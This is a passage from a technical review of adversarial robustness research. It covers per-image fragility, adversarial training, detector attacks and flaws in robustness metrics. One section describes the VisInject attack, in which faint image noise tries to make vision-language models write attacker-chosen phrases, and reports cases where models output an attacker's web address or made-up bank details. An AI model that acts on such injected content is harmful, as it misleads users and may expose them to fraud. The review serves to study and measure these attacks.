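One of the 12, a nine-layer network, had a mean critical ε of 0.072 on the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a median of 0.064. It puts about two thirds of images within a factor of 1.64 of the median, between 0.039 and 0.10, and 95% between 0.024 and 0.17. A few very robust images pull the mean up, so about 60% of images are more fragile than the average. A normal curve would fit badly because it would give about 3% of images a critical ε below zero, which is impossible.

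The fit is less informative about the most fragile images, which matter most to an attacker. A log-normal curve with this mean and standard deviation puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.005. But the most fragile of the 95 images on this network had a recorded value of 0.003, which normally means the true value is below 0.005. Either the curve is wrong at the fragile end, or the verifier ran out of time on that image and its critical ε is higher than recorded. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical cumulative curves. That gap is usually in the middle, where most of the images are, so one or two poorly fitted images at the fragile end hardly affect the result.

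There are other reasons to treat the log-normal shape as a convenient description rather than a law. With fewer than 100 images per network, the test can miss moderate departures from that shape. When Bosman and colleagues took 400 other training images for five of the networks, the new values looked much like the old ones but no longer passed the test. The researchers think the test is too strict for large samples of rounded values. That may be right, but a larger sample also makes a small real departure easier to detect.

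The spread in critical ε looks better established than the exact shape of its distribution. Training and test images did not differ significantly in critical ε on any of the 12 networks, so the variation isn't just a side effect of the network having memorized some images better than others.

### After adversarial training

Adversarial training raises critical ε for most images, but the increase varies from image to image. The table gives results on test images for two MNIST architectures from Bosman and colleagues, one fully connected and one convolutional.

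| Network | Training | Images in the sample | Lowest critical ε | Mean critical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | standard | 93 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Fully connected | single-step attacks | 100 | 0.017 | 0.223 |
| Fully connected | PGD attacks | 77 | 0.007 | 0.290 |
| Convolutional | standard | 100 | 0.047 | 0.127 |
| Convolutional | PGD attacks, budget 0.3 | 98 | 0.137 | 0.288 |

With PGD training, the fully connected network's mean rose to four times its old value, but the lowest value rose only from 0.005 to 0.007, a single step of the search grid. The higher mean hides the fact that at least one image was still about as easy to attack as the weakest image before training. On the convolutional network, the lowest value nearly tripled and the mean slightly more than doubled, so training can also make the weakest images harder to attack.

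The means can also overstate the trained network's robustness. After PGD training, the fully connected network classified only 77 of the 100 test images correctly, down from 93. If training causes a fragile image to be misclassified, that image drops out of the sample and the mean goes up.

Adversarial training changed the shape of the distribution too. On MNIST, the log-normal fit mostly failed for the adversarially trained networks. On the GTSRB traffic signs, a fully connected network passed the test for a log-normal fit only after adversarial training. Bosman and colleagues found no consistent pattern across datasets.

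Their results on photographs are too incomplete to settle the question. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the verifier couldn't resolve any query for 30% of the test images. The share was 51% after adversarial training with single-step attacks and 62% after PGD training. If the unresolved images are also harder to attack or more complicated, the remaining images misrepresent how much robustness varies. For GTSRB, the verifier returned a result for nearly every image, but the results were often imprecise. On the larger of the two fully connected networks after PGD training, the average proven lower bound was 0.015, and the average gap between that bound and the smallest successful attack was 0.029, about twice the bound itself.

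The best direct measurements of critical ε come from tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, and the best evidence from photographs comes from attacks transferred between older models. Both show large differences between images, but neither gives a reliable figure for their size on a modern model.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, so an attack can succeed to different degrees. The attack can change the answer in some way or make the model write a phrase the attacker chose. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured the two separately.

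The attack starts with a single strange-looking image, optimized to make several models write a target phrase whatever the user asks. A second network turns that image into faint noise, at most 16/255 per pixel, which is added to ordinary pictures. Combining seven pictures, seven target phrases and three sets of models gave 147 attacked pictures. Up to four small open models then answered 15 harmless questions about each attacked picture and its clean original, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

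A text-comparison program counted the answer as changed in 66.4% of the pairs. Almost all of the variation was between models. Three models changed between 98.6% and 100% of their answers, while the fourth, BLIP-2, changed none of its 2,205. The attacker's target phrase appeared far less often. Another language model, acting as judge, found some trace of it in 50 pairs (0.76%), a clear variant or the phrase itself in 19, and the exact phrase in 2.

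Each picture appears in 945 pairs, so we can convert the published percentages for each picture into counts.

| Picture | Answer changed | Pairs with any trace of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned bill | 66.6% | 13 |
| Code editor | 66.7% | 11 |
| Dog | 66.7% | 8 |
| Person, photo collage | 66.7% | 8 |
| Web page | 66.1% | 5 |
| Cat | 66.7% | 5 |
| Chat window | 65.2% | 0 |

BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, so the success rate in the middle column cannot exceed 66.7%. Every image is at or close to that limit. As with MI-FGSM above, the attack was too strong for the success rate to separate the images. But the language-model judge counted only substantial changes, and its rates ranged from 33% of pairs for the chat window to 52% for the dog.

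Liu and Lao conclude that injections cluster on documents and screenshots. The counts only partly support this. The four documents and screenshots average 7.25 hits each and the three photographs average 7, because the bill and the code editor take many hits but the chat window takes none. The pattern is clearer among the stronger hits, where the picture already contained the kind of text the attacker wanted. On the code screenshot, one model described a web browser and wrote out the attacker's web address. On the bill, another model was supposed to ask for a card number but instead listed an account number and bank details that it had made up. A picture's vulnerability therefore depends on what the attacker wants, just as an image can be close to one wrong class and far from another.

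Fifty hits on seven pictures is very little evidence, and the 15 questions about one attacked picture aren't independent, so one or two unusually effective pictures could account for much of the difference. All four models have fewer than 4 billion parameters. In a single test, Liu and Lao also uploaded their strongest example to GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, which detected distortion in the image and read the code correctly.

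Studies of other vision-language models often report one attack success rate per model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets and only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. The error margins measure how much the average varied over four runs, so they don't show whether the same images failed each time. A 45% rate could mean that 45% of images always fail or that each image fails a little under half the time, and a defender would need to respond differently in the two cases.

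### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some classifiers, unlike the attack detectors discussed earlier, decide whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator. Their test images fall naturally into groups by generator or subject, so it is simple to check whether some kinds are easier to attack.

*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) reports the accuracy of UnivFD, a detector of AI-generated images, on each of 19 test sets. Without an attack, UnivFD was right on 97.0% of the set from StarGAN, an older type of generator, and on 94.2% of a set from a latent diffusion model, a newer type. Under an MI-FGSM attack, accuracy fell to 0.1% on the first and 33.8% on the second. It fell to between 5% and 21% on the sets from other generators of the older type, and to between 31% and 34% on the diffusion sets. Under the weaker CW attack,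 accuracy was 83.1% on the StarGAN set and 83.7% on the latent diffusion set. Neither these results nor the accuracy without an attack could have predicted that UnivFD would have almost no accuracy on the StarGAN set under MI-FGSM.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, grouped images by subject instead. They generated 100 pictures from each of ten prompts, such as street scenes, wildlife, portraits and protests, and attacked two detectors. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16/255, and only in a strip across the top or bottom that covered 22% of the picture's height. It also had to survive the kind of resizing and compression that social media platforms apply. They report that the share of fakes that passed as real varied between prompts.

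It is hard to say how much of that variation is real. For the same detector and strip, one table in the paper gives an overall rate of 78% and another gives 36%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The second figure has a confidence interval from 29% to 42%, which suggests a test set of about 200 fake pictures, or roughly 20 per prompt. With so few pictures, two equally vulnerable prompts could easily differ by 15 or 20 points by chance.

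## Why are some images easier to attack, and can they be recognised in advance?

An image is easy to attack if a small change to its pixels takes it across the model's decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. Unlike in the linear classifier, the logit margin in a neural network changes faster around some images than others, so an image can be easy to attack because its margin is small or because the margin falls quickly as the pixels change.

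### Margin, steepness and curvature

The first-order estimate of an image's distance to the decision boundary is its logit margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient at that image. The FMN attack uses this estimate to set its first budgets. An image with a margin of 2.0 and a gradient of size 100 has an estimated distance of 0.02, while one with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of size 5 has an estimated distance of 0.10. The model is much more confident about the first image, but by this estimate a perturbation one fifth as large is enough to change its prediction.

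The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. If the slope varies, the local Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope anywhere in a region around the image, still gives a lower bound. The margin g can't fall by more than L per unit of distance, so critical ε is at least g / L, as long as that distance stays inside the region. With a margin of 1 and a slope of 10 at the image, the first-order estimate is 0.10. If the slope reaches 25 somewhere nearby, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.04, and the true distance could be above or below 0.10.

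Curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, include it in the estimate. They started from CLEVER, a 2018 score that estimates the local Lipschitz constant by sampling gradients around the image, and replaced the sampling with one measurement of the curvature κ along the steepest downhill direction:

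distance ≈ 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

When κ is zero, this reduces to g / b, which is 0.10 for g = 1 and b = 10 as before. If κ = −40, the margin falls faster and faster, and the distance shrinks to 0.085. If κ = 40, the fall slows and the distance grows to 0.138. At κ = 60, the margin would stop falling at about 0.17 and then rise, so the formula has no solution. Under the approximation, no change along that line causes an error.

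Both formulas can misjudge the distance to the nearest error because they follow one straight line from the image and consider only one rival class. The nearest error may lie in another direction or belong to another class. In a ReLU network, κ is zero almost everywhere because the network is linear between the points where units switch on or off. The slope jumps at those points, and neither formula accounts for this. A very small gradient can also produce impossible distances. For example, a margin of 1 and a gradient of size 0.01 give an L∞ distance of 100, although no pixel can change by more than 1.

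### Is the weakness in the image or in the model?

Some images are probably easy to attack on any model. A handwritten 4 with a nearly closed top looks like a 9, so any sensible boundary between the two digits passes close to it. Other images may be easy to attack only because one network learned an oddly placed boundary.

Bosman and colleagues compared the critical ε of the same images across their 12 ordinary MNIST networks. For each pair of networks, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both networks rank the images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.55 on training images, ranging from 0.18 to 0.82, and 0.39 on test images, ranging from 0.13 to 0.72. The correlation was lower on test images for 61 of the 66 pairs, and for one pair it fell from 0.74 to 0.27.

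So the image matters, but its weakness on one network is a poor guide to its weakness on another. If critical ε is roughly log-normal on both networks, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 38% of the images in one network's weakest fifth are also in the other's, compared with 20% by chance. In the least similar pair of networks, many images were weak for one and strong for the other. Even when two networks both failed on an image, they often confused it with different digits.

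The networks may agree less on test images than on training images because part of their agreement comes from having learned from the same pictures. An operator's images are new, so the lower figure is the relevant one, but it is rough. Each correlation comes from at most 100 images and could easily be off by 0.15 or more. Networks with similar architectures tended to agree more, and the best match on training images was between two versions of one design with different widths. Bosman and colleagues note that all 12 networks had similar training, so they can't tell whether the agreement would hold with a different training method.

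Changing the attack seems to alter the ranking of images much less than changing the model does. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, ranked CIFAR images by the smallest change that a simple one-step attack needed, then ranked them again with five other attacks. On each of three models, the Spearman correlations between the one-step ranking and the others were between 0.82 and 0.95. The comparison with changing the model is loose because the datasets and networks differ from those of Bosman and colleagues. The result also doesn't carry over to text classifiers, where the rankings from two attacks correlated at less than 0.2 in Raina and Gales's *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

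### Real patterns and quirks

Whether a weakness belongs to the data or to one network also depends on how the attack succeeds. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models rely on patterns that predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. An attacker can add or remove such a pattern without visibly changing the picture. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated one of the 2019 experiments. They attacked CIFAR-10 training images so that a model assigned each one a randomly chosen class, relabelled the images with those classes and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 62% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

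Crawford and colleagues then made attacked images that fooled one network but left other copies of it unaffected. Training on these images gave 11.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing. They call such images adversarial bugs, because they exploit quirks of one trained network rather than patterns in the data. After a random mixture of small changes, such as crops, flips and rotations, the model went back to the correct class for about 86% of the bugs, but kept the wrong class for 95% of ordinary attacked images.

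To measure how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. They took the difference between the copies' average outputs on the original and attacked images, and divided it by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the attack changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a result near 0 means the attack works only on the network it was built for. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

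| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Small attacks mostly exploited quirks of the network, and large ones mostly exploited patterns in the data. On the ordinary network, this shift happened at attack sizes between 1/255 and 5/255. The images that fail at 1/255 are the most fragile, so much of their weakness may be specific to that network. This would help explain why Bosman and colleagues' rankings agree only moderately, though nobody has tested the link directly.

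Curvature is relevant here too, because the model's error changed much more sharply around bugs than around clean images or attacked images that used real patterns. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for network weights that still work well after small changes to them, reduced the share of bugs at every budget up to 5/255. It also raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it did not make the patterns themselves harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average L∞ change of 0.013 after either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

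The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think bugs and real patterns lie on a continuous scale. At 1/255, the share of bugs is 64% with a cut-off of 0.10 but 23% with 0.01. The method also assumes that copies of a network learn nearly the same boundaries. Where they don't, a real pattern could be mistaken for a bug.

### The ratio of the top two probabilities

The predictors that need the least computation use only the model's output on the clean image. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the probability of the second most likely class by that of the most likely one, the same ratio that separated their easiest and hardest images. Across the 19,025 ImageNet images, this ratio's correlation with the number of times an attack transferred was 0.42 to 0.58, depending on the attack. Its correlation with the size of the smallest successful change was between −0.54 and −0.66, so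 the change tended to be smaller when the two probabilities were closer.

One minus the top probability did about equally well. A third measure, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, did clearly worse, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 in absolute value. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for about a third of the variation between images. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the ratio identified fragile images more reliably than sturdy ones.

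The ratio depends only on the logit margin. Models turn logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest is e⁻ᵍ, where g is the margin. A margin of 1 gives a ratio of 0.37, and a margin of 3 gives 0.05. Ranking images by the ratio on one model therefore reverses their ranking by margin. The ratio reflects the margin in the first-order estimate but leaves out the steepness, which may be one reason the correlations are only moderate. Another possible reason is that the 2021 study measured transferred attacks, whose success also depends on the model that produced them.

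### Training a predictor on other models

Raina and Gales tried to predict which images are easy to attack without access to the model under attack. They took three ordinary image classifiers and measured the smallest successful one-step attack on each image. They called an image attackable if it needed a change below 0.05 and robust if it needed one above 0.39. For each classifier, they trained a small network to predict these labels from the classifier's internal encoding of the image. They then averaged the three networks' predictions and tested the average on new images and on a fourth model, a wide ResNet.

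They compared this detector with two simple rules, one based on the three known models' average confidence and the other on the fourth model's own confidence. They scored each method by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are weak with the share of weak images that the method flags. These are the results on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images to find | Trained detector | Known models' confidence | Fourth model's confidence |
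|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the fourth model | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| Attackable on all four models | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.792 |
| Attackable on the fourth model only | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Robust on all four models | 0.565 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

The detector was most clearly successful at finding the sturdy images, which confidence hardly identified at all. Its lead over confidence was small for attackable images, and on CIFAR-10 the fourth model's own confidence was slightly better at finding all the images attackable on that model (0.693 against 0.683). High F1 scores are also easy to get when the target group is large. If 71% of images were attackable on all four models, a rule that flagged every image would score 0.83.

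None of the three methods could find images that were weak only for the fourth model. Each scored 0.018, the same as flagging every image would score if just under 1% of them belonged to this group. Even the fourth model's own confidence did not help, so confidence on the clean image may not reflect this kind of weakness.

Raina and Gales also repeated the test with PGD, a stronger attack that the detector had not been trained on. The detector kept its small lead on attackable images and still beat confidence on sturdy ones, but its scores there fell to 0.233 on CIFAR-100 and 0.048 on CIFAR-10. Developers can also use the detector's ranking in adversarial training to attack only the images that need it. In the CIFAR-10 test, attacking the 40% ranked weakest gave nearly as much robustness as attacking them all.

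### When the margin alone is enough

The logit margin works much better on adversarially trained models. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. They proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack budget, a cut-off on the logit margin can separate vulnerable images from robust ones.

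Suppose that image A is closer to the boundary than image B but has the larger margin. At any budget between their two distances, A is vulnerable and B is not. Any margin cut-off that flags A also flags B, because B's margin is smaller, so no cut-off separates them. If no such pair exists, the margin of the vulnerable image farthest from the boundary is a perfect cut-off.

Real models are only approximately margin-consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close they come. They used a minimum-norm attack on 32 adversarially trained models, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, to estimate the distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the decision boundary. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of images by margin with the ranking by estimated distance. If the two rankings agree on a share s of all pairs of images, τ is 2s − 1. For 30 of the models τ was between 0.68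 and 0.85, so the margin put 84% to 93% of pairs in the same order as the estimated distance.

They also set the cut-off to catch 95% of the images that an attacker could break at 8/255. On those 30 models, it wrongly flagged 12% to 33% of the robust images. This task differs from attack detection, because the flagged images are clean ones that an attacker could break. Computing the margin takes one forward pass, while a full attack takes thousands. An evaluator can also attack 500 images, use the results to choose the cut-off, and estimate robust accuracy on the rest from their margins.

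On the other two models τ was only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same procedure wrongly flagged more than 80% of the sturdy images. Both models were trained with methods that try to increase each image's distance to the boundary directly. The second had a robust accuracy of about 64%, among the highest in the test, so an evaluator can't assume that a robust model is margin-consistent. For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with measured distances to predict the distance from the model's internal features. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62 and cut the share of sturdy images wrongly flagged to 51% and 33%.

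### Why it can fail on ordinary models

A limit on steepness doesn't by itself make the margin a good predictor of distance to the boundary. Suppose the local Lipschitz constant is at most 50 and two images are 0.02 and 0.04 from the boundary. Their margins can't exceed 1.0 and 2.0, but they could be 0.8 and 0.3, so the closer image would have the larger margin. The margin ranks images correctly if the slope towards the boundary is about the same for all of them, since dividing every margin by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

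Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that this is roughly what happens in robust models. If the network maps pixels to internal features in a way that preserves distances up to a common scale, the last layer's margins are proportional to distances in pixels. Consistent with this, they found that distance in pixels correlated with distance in the features, which in turn correlated with the logit margin. Adversarial training encourages gentle slopes around the training images. Because ordinary training does not, a confident prediction can sit on a steep slope, as with the first image in the opening example.

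Conventional budgets can also leave little to predict. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0.7% at 8/255, so a rule that called every image vulnerable would almost always be right, and no predictor could do much better. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that distances may mean little on such fragile models, but that goes too far for smaller budgets, because critical ε varied widely on the ordinary MNIST networks. At small budgets, however, attacks on ordinary networks mostly exploit quirks that an image's clean margin may not reflect.

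The published correlations are consistent with this account but don't prove it. For normally distributed data, a Kendall's τ of 0.75 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.92. Ozbulak and colleagues found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.66 for their standard ImageNet models. However, the two studies used different images and distance measures, and Ngnawé and colleagues tested only robust models, so nobody has made a direct comparison.

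Margin consistency can also weaken in a robust model. Long training can pull all the images of a class towards a single point in the model's internal features, which would erase the differences in margin. Margin consistency may also be weaker on new images. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, built a classifier of lung tumour slides around margin consistency and report a τ of 0.88 in training but 0.64 in validation. This τ measures agreement between the model's features and its logits, so it doesn't measure how well the margin predicts distance in pixels.

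The attacked images that Ngnawé and colleagues generated had very small margins, so the cut-off would have flagged them along with the vulnerable clean ones. Their margins were small because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. An attacker with perturbation budget left can avoid the cut-off by continuing until the wrong class has a large margin.

### Predicting how long an attack will take

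In a September 2026 study, Xu and colleagues tested a predictor that includes steepness and curvature on YOLOv8s, a program that finds and labels objects in pictures. The model had no adversarial training, and the attacks they studied make people vanish from its output. The margin is the logarithm of the detector's confidence in a person minus the logarithm of the minimum confidence it needs to report one. Their Quad-CLEVER score applies the curvature formula to each detected person and takes the smallest distance in the image, because they count an attack as successful if at least one person disappears.

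The researchers fine-tuned the detector on two datasets: BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, and EventPed, a harder set of outdoor pictures of pedestrians. They ran two attacks, PGD and TOG. TOG targets the detector's estimate of whether an object is present. Each attack had up to 500 steps, and its total L2 change could not exceed 2.0. They recorded how many steps each attack took before the detector stopped detecting one of the people in the image.

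For PGD, the Spearman correlation between the score and the number of steps was 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. For TOG it was 0.607 and 0.701. A second table in the paper gives slightly higher EventPed figures, 0.929 and 0.735, without explaining the difference. On BDD100K, TOG's correlation fell from 0.74 for pictures with one person to 0.50 for pictures with three. Xu and colleagues suggest that the score describes only the most vulnerable person, while TOG's progress depends on how the detections of several people interact.

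The PGD results are less surprising than they look, because the score estimates an image's distance from the boundary and PGD's step count is nearly a measurement of the same distance. The step size was 0.005, so if each step moves the image by that L2 distance, an image 0.1 from the boundary would need about 20 steps. TOG is a harder test because it lowers a different quantity from the one in the score.

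The ranking was accurate enough to help an attacker. Xu and colleagues gave more attack steps to images with high scores and fewer to those with low scores. On BDD100K, PGD's success rate was 5.8 points higher than when they assigned the same step counts to images at random, and 3.5 points higher than when every image got the same number of steps. But on EventPed, PGD did 0.4 points worse than with equal steps, and TOG did only 0.07 points better than with randomly assigned steps.

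All these results come from one detector and two gradient-based attacks, with an attacker who has full access to the model. The study measured attack steps rather than the smallest successful change, so it doesn't show how accurately the score predicts critical ε. Xu and colleagues also don't compare their score with the first-order estimate g / b or with the detector's confidence alone. Without the comparison with g / b, we can't tell whether the curvature term, which requires an extra calculation for every person in the picture, improves the ranking.

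## What does an average robustness figure leave out?

A robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 means that the model still classified 70% of the test images correctly under attacks of up to that size. Readers can't tell from this figure how close those images came to being misclassified, or what kinds of images made up the other 30%. Averages of other quantities, such as certified radii, also leave out information, and researchers who competed to improve one such average ended up with models that did worse on hard images.

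### One budget

Suppose two models both classify the same ten images correctly. On model A, three images have a critical ε of 1/255 and seven have 9/255. On model B, three have 7/255 and seven have 20/255.

| Budget | Robust accuracy, model A | Robust accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 70% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 70% |

Model B is at least as good as model A at every budget, and 30 or 70 points better at most budgets up to 20/255. The conventional budget of 8/255 falls in the narrow range where the two tie.

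In this example B is never worse, but real curves can cross. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, compared small networks that read MNIST digits. At a budget of 0.012, about 3/255, one network was robust on 94.8% of images and another on 93.9%. At 0.04, about 10/255, the first was robust on 40.4% and the second on 71.9%. An evaluator who tested only at the smaller budget would have chosen the network that is far weaker at the larger one. These percentages seem to leave out images that the network misread before any attack, because the second network read only 93.5% of the 1,000 test images correctly. If we count those as failures, the first network leads by about 92% to 88% at the smaller budget and trails by about 39% to 67% at the larger.

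RobustBench still ranks models at one budget per track. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's four tracks. The newest dates from 2024, and MeanSparse, a method from that year, leads every track.

| Track | Budget | Leader's accuracy with no attack | Leader's robust accuracy | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 18.3 points |
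| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 30.4 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16.7 points |

Robust accuracy also combines the errors a model makes without an attack with those the attack causes. The ImageNet leader misclassifies 21.2% of images without an attack, which is more than the 16.7% it misclassifies only when attacked.

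The ranking of defences depends heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the leaderboard's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed places by at least five positions under L2, and all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. There is also no strong reason to prefer the standard values. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports finding no rigorous justification for the usual L∞ budget of about 0.03. The usual argument is that a change this small doesn't alter what the picture shows, but that is equally true of 0.02 and probably of 0.04. The paper also suggests that the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy may partly reflect the choice of budget, since a model that looks accurate but fragile at 0.03 may be at its best at a smaller ε.

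As early as 2019, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* included a CIFAR-10 defence that beat standard adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences and found that twelve reported results at a single budget and only five examined a wide range.

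### Averaging the certified radius

An evaluator can avoid choosing a budget by averaging distances instead of counting the images that stay correctly classified under attack. Research on randomized smoothing usually reports the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with a radius of zero for any image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customized a model and claimed a new best result. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR, although their certified accuracy was not better at every radius.

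Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius (ACR). Take a classifier that answers "cat" whatever the input. If an evaluator tests it on N noisy copies of a cat image, all N answers are correct, so the evaluator can conclude with confidence 1 − α that p_A, the probability of a correct answer under noise, is at least α^(1/N). As N grows, this bound approaches 1 and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) grows without limit. The average does too, even though the radius is zero on every input that isn't a cat.

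The growth is very slow, so the theorem alone wouldn't worry a practitioner. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, a radius of 3.8 takes 100,000 noisy copies per image, and a radius of about 6 would take ten billion. The comparison with a sensible classifier is more troubling. Suppose half the test images are cats and half are dogs, and a second classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Sun and colleagues calculated both classifiers' averages for three values of N.

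| Noisy copies per image | ACR, always answers "cat" | ACR, right on 90% of copies of every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice, though by small margins. Above 200 copies, the useless classifier, which gets every dog wrong, always has the larger average radius. Its radius on cats keeps growing as the evaluator draws more copies, while the radius of the second classifier, which handles both animals, can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. At the standard 100,000 copies, the same formulas give averages of about 1.9 for the first classifier and 1.26 for the second.

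The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹, which is fairly flat in the middle and very steep near 1. The radius grows at a rate of σ√(2π)·exp(z²/2) per unit of p_A, where z = Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 1, that rate is 2.5 at p_A = 0.5, about 37 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an image the model already handles well increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another image increases its radius from 0 to 0.7. The two improvements count the same in the average, even though the second turns an image that the model always gets wrong under noise into one that it gets right with a guarantee. An increase in p_A that stays below 0.5 doesn't change the average.

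Results from published training methods fit this arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared plain training on noisy images with five newer methods. At all three noise levels they tried, every newer method had a higher ACR than plain training but a lower accuracy at radius zero. The newer methods had more images with p_A close to 1 and also more with p_A close to 0. The size of the gradient that each image contributes is one sign of where the training effort went. In plain training, the average gradient of easy images (p_A above 0.5) was less than half that of hard ones. In CAT-RS, the newer method with the highest ACR, it was more than four times that of hard ones.

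To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to produce such gains, the researchers made three changes to plain training. After a warm-up period, they discarded the training images that were still hard for the model. They then trained more often on the remaining images with larger estimated radii. Finally, they searched for noise that would still fool the model on images that were already easy, and trained on that noise. The table gives results at σ = 1.

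| Training | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 1.0 | At radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.534 | 51.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Hard images discarded | 0.665 | 46.8% | 28.7% | 12.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| All three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

Discarding hard images accounted for a little under half of CAT-RS's gain, and the three changes together exceeded the full gain. On ImageNet, they recovered 85% to 97% of the best method's gain, depending on the noise level.

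The methods in the last three rows do better than plain training at large radii, so an operator who needs a guarantee at radius 1.0 should prefer any of them. But the models they produce misclassify five to ten more images in every hundred when nobody is attacking. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system with a high ACR that never learns to recognize certain people.

### Classes

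Hard images also cluster in particular classes. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, measured robust accuracy class by class for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in its ten classes. Under attack, the network correctly classified 71.9% of ships but only 21.2% of cats. With 1,000 test images per class, chance would account for only a few points of that 50.7-point gap. Zhi and colleagues think the gap arises because some classes look more alike than others. Under attack, the network mostly confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another, and seldom confused any of them with cars or trucks. In 2021, Benz and colleagues also found gaps of more than 30 points between classes.

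Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, looked for the same pattern in 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all trained against L2 attacks. They scored each image with the GREAT Score, which doesn't require running an attack, and averaged the scores within each class. A correctly classified image scores √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the gap between the probability the model gives the correct class and the highest probability it gives any other class. A misclassified image scores zero.

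Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models and dog in the other four. Automobile was the strongest in ten. One model from 2020 had an average score of 0.488, but scored 0.218 on cats and 0.652 on automobiles. When the researchers re-ranked the models after subtracting half the gap between the strongest and weakest class from each model's average, that model fell from second place to fifth.

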